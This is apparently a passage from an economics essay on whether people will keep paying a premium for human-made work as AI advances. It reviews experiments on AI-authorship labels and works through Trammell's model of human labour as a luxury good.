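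Readers can rate a story without giving anything up, so *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) tested whether the penalty for AI authorship also affects what they will give up to keep reading. The researchers had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the author Jason Brown and showed it to 654 Americans. Half believed Brown had written it, and the other half knew that ChatGPT had. The researchers stopped the story partway through and asked each reader how much of a 50-cent bonus, and how many minutes of typing work, they would give up to read the ending. A random draw then set the amount required, so readers had no reason to misstate what the ending was worth to them.

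The AI label lowered readers' ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations. It lowered their offers by only 0.2 cents, or about 1 percent, and the typing time by less than 2 percent, and neither difference was statistically significant. Afterwards, 36.6 percent said they would pay more for human writing, but the label made no significant difference even to their offers.

Abel and Johnson suggest that what people say may be a poor guide to what they will pay. Their figures are consistent with a small premium for human writing, though. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered about 4.8 cents more. If a lower rating caused by the AI label reduced offers at the same rate, the label should have cut the average offer of 18 cents by about 1.3 cents. The experiment could rule out a drop in offers of more than 0.18 standard deviations, probably two or three cents, so it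 could easily have missed a drop of 1.3 cents. The readers were also halfway through the story, and curiosity about the ending may have outweighed any objection to the author.

People's stated intentions vary widely between studies. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, twice the share in Abel and Johnson's sample. Results also depend on how researchers present the choice. In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025), 250 people rated art on a scale, and another 102 chose between two works. The choices showed a preference for human art that the ratings did not reliably show. Shoppers usually see alternatives side by side, so an experiment with a single story may understate the premium.

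Imas has also run an experiment with real money, which he described to Patel. People bid for an art print after he told them that either a person or an AI had made it. When there was only one copy, they offered much more for the human print. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human print fell a lot, while the price of the AI print did not fall. Imas thinks buyers of the single human print were paying for a connection with the artist, which is weaker when there are 500 copies, and that they already saw the AI print as a mass-produced commodity.

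For *The Creativity of AI*, Prisse (2026) commissioned drawings, logos and watercolour landscapes from artists and used an image generator to make new versions of them. In an auction, participants bid more for the AI landscapes than for the originals. The pictures were not identical, so this doesn't measure the effect of a label, but it shows that a better-looking product can outweigh any preference buyers have for a human artist.

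Outside the laboratory, Imas's main example is Starbucks. As Fortune (2026) reported, the chain spent years cutting staff and automating its stores, then began hiring more baristas. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic mugs and good seats with persuading customers to stay. But mugs and seats are not human labour, and the staff cuts may have failed because the service got worse. A cleaner test would compare a café where robots served coffee just as quickly and pleasantly with a more expensive café next door staffed by baristas.

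### Whether the preference lasts

Some evidence counts against the idea that people prefer human work only because AI is new to them. Raj, Berg and Seamans ran their experiments between March 2023 and June 2024, while AI models were improving quickly, and the penalty for work labelled as AI-generated persisted. Abel and Johnson found that familiarity with AI made no significant difference to the label's effect.

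In a study that psychologists describe in Scientific American, people who learned how AI art is made found it less morally acceptable but no less beautiful. Telling them that some of the works had been exhibited, sold or praised did not make them more accepting. If people object to how companies trained the models, better images won't change their minds, but paying artists to license their work might.

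These results cover a short period, and Raj, Berg and Seamans leave open whether the penalty will persist, shrink or reverse. A study that followed the same people for ten years would be much better evidence. Chess offers the closest evidence of that kind, since its human champions have kept their audience for nearly three decades. But chess is a contest between people, and its spectators may care about achievement in a way that people buying a birthday card or asking for legal advice don't.

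Susskind suggests that tastes could even turn towards machines. Listeners might come to value a piece of music because an AI wrote it, drawing on more human experience than any composer could have. Imas doubts that the taste for human company will fade, because people who feel uneasy about handing their social life to an AI are more likely to find a partner and have children than people who don't. Even if he is right, natural selection takes many generations, so his argument is little help in predicting wages in the lifetime of anyone now working.

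### How a mild taste can dominate spending

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that even a weak preference for human work, such as a willingness to pay a few percent more for it, can in principle keep the labour share high when machines can do everything. He also explains why he doesn't expect this to happen.

Suppose a person's satisfaction, u, depends on the quantity of machine-made goods, K, and of human work, L:

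u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L).

Here e is about 2.718, so e^−K shrinks towards zero as K grows. Machine-made goods can therefore add at most 10 to a person's satisfaction and human work at most 1, so people could live well without any human work.

To find out how they divide their spending, Trammell uses marginal utility, the extra satisfaction from a little more of something. It is 10e^−K for machine-made goods and e^−L for human work. Buyers switch from one to the other until the two prices are in the same proportion as the marginal utilities. Spending on each is price times quantity, so when L is fixed at 1, the share of spending that goes to human work is

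e^−1 / (10K × e^−K + e^−1).

| Machine-made goods (K) | Labour share | Machine-made goods that one unit of human work buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 9% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 52% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99% | 810 |

The labour share falls at first because people have few machine-made goods and badly want more. After K passes 1, each further increase in K adds so little satisfaction that total spending on machine-made goods falls. Someone who watched the share drop from 29 to 9 percent could easily conclude that it was heading for zero.

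The taste for human work stays mild throughout. At K = 10, a person who lost all human work would lose only about 6 percent of their satisfaction. Yet they spend 99 percent of their income on it, because more of anything else would add almost nothing to their satisfaction. Going from 5 to 10 units of machine-made goods adds 0.07, while one unit of human work adds 0.63. Trammell imagines people with warehouses full of luxury cars, clothes and fresh food. Anyone among them who likes concerts even slightly would rather have a concert ticket than a second set of warehouses.

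The same result follows from any formula in which satisfaction from machine-made goods has an upper limit and human work stays scarce. The value of one more machine-made unit eventually falls by more than half each time the quantity doubles, so spending on these goods shrinks as they become more plentiful. The supply of human work can't grow in the same way, because each person can do only one person's work.

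Trammell thinks this possibility is hard to see in standard economic models because they lump consumer goods and machinery together as "output". In such a model, labour keeps its share of income only if people are needed to produce both. In his example, robots build more robots without help, and human work is scarce only in making consumer goods. Restrepo's ceiling on wages doesn't apply here, since no amount of compute can supply a human performance.

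Human work is also a luxury in this example. When there are 5 machine-made units and 1 unit of human work per person, anyone with less than about 38 percent of the average income spends nothing on human work. A very rich person spends about five-sixths of their budget on it. Imas makes a similar argument from history in *What Will Be Scarce?*. As countries industrialised, spending moved from food to manufactured goods and then to services, and rising incomes account for about three times as much of that shift as changing prices. He expects AI to make people richer and shift their spending again, towards relational goods. He adds that people want things partly because others don't have them, and growth never fully satisfies that want.

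### Why Trammell expects the labour share to fall anyway

Other things besides human work will stay scarce, including natural beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths for private jets, patented products and inventions that nobody can yet mass-produce. Any of these could absorb the money that people no longer want to spend on cars and clothes. Human performance doesn't start with an advantage over them. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of the American economy, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6 percent, while mining makes up 1.2 percent.

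Contests can absorb unlimited amounts of machine-made goods. If two companies are suing each other and both double their spending on AI lawyers, neither is better off, but neither can cut back alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. When only a buyer's share of the total matters, doubling the total roughly halves the value of each unit, so spending on the contest stays constant however much the machines produce. That would keep the labour share below 100 percent without pushing it to zero. Military spending, by contrast, could take an ever larger part of the economy if the larger force almost always wins, because each extra unit would keep its full value.

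Consuming human work also takes time. Trammell changes his formula so that L is the fraction of a person's time spent on something human-intrinsic, and N is the quality of the machine-made alternative:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L.

Spending all your time on the human service gives a satisfaction of 1, and spending none gives N(1 − e^−K). If the second figure is larger, any time spent on the human service makes you worse off, so you would turn it down even if it were free, though you might still value the human touch.

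Trammell gives the example of choosing between Waymo's driverless taxis and Uber's human drivers. Many passengers already prefer the driverless ride, and he expects nearly everyone will eventually. A rich passenger who prefers it wouldn't take the Uber even if it were free, much as few people today would accept a free ride on a slow, bumpy horse once the novelty had worn off. Appetite is limited, as time is, so eating a meal cooked by a human means giving up one from a better robot chef.

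This argument is strongest for services that people choose instead of something else, such as a play or a guided walk. It is weaker when the human contact is part of something the customer is doing anyway. A patient has to get the diagnosis somehow, and hearing it from a doctor may take no longer than hearing it from a machine. Imas's version of the relational sector, in which people keep small parts of many jobs, would therefore shrink less than one made up of concerts as customers' time becomes more valuable. Patients could still prefer the machine if it explained the illness better.

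New products are the biggest problem for the example, because its upper limit of 10 assumes nobody invents anything better. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend nearly everything on singers. A thousand years later, songs still take a negligible share of spending, because people also buy things like cars and smartphones, which no number of horses can replace. Advanced AI would be able to invent new products as well as make them.

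Trammell compares human work to Coca-Cola, which kept its identity and could restrict its supply. Its original drink still fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today, as rivals invented other drinks. He concedes that human identity may be harder to compete with, since it is difficult to imagine people paying more to watch robots play football. Imas agrees that labour's share of income goes to zero if the variety of machine-made goods grows fast enough. The two disagree less about the theory than about how quickly people will tire of what machines offer, which neither can measure yet.

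Another difficulty is that someone has to spend money on human work. Patel points out that machines don't buy coffee from baristas, so money spent on machine-made goods returns to human workers only if the machines' owners spend it on human work. Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors and dancers, but most of his wealth stays in Meta shares. Trammell adds that people who never tire of accumulating capital will save more than others and end up owning most of it. Imas replies that if everyone else has enough, investment will earn less, and the rich will have more reason to spend. Lower returns may discourage someone from investing in another yacht factory, but they would not stop someone who wants to colonise space.

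### Who would earn the money

Even if people spent a sizeable share of their income on human-intrinsic work, most workers might receive little of it. Trammell notes that a few top entertainers could keep the labour share up while everyone else's wages fell as a fraction of the economy. Suppose human-intrinsic work brought in 20 percent of national income and the top entertainers took three-quarters of that. All other workers would share 5 percent, compared with the roughly 53 percent that American workers receive now. Their pay could still rise in absolute terms if the economy grew enough, which Trammell thinks is possible but not certain.

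Pay inequality would depend on why customers wanted a person. If they wanted achievement, they would want the best, and broadcasting lets a hundred million people watch the same footballer. If they wanted company or a connection with the maker, one provider couldn't serve so many. Imas's buyers paid much less for the human-made print when there were 500 copies, and a widow who wants someone to talk to on Sunday afternoons needs a listener who is free then. That kind of work would spread income more widely, but many people can do it, so it would pay well only if customers were able and willing to buy a lot of it.
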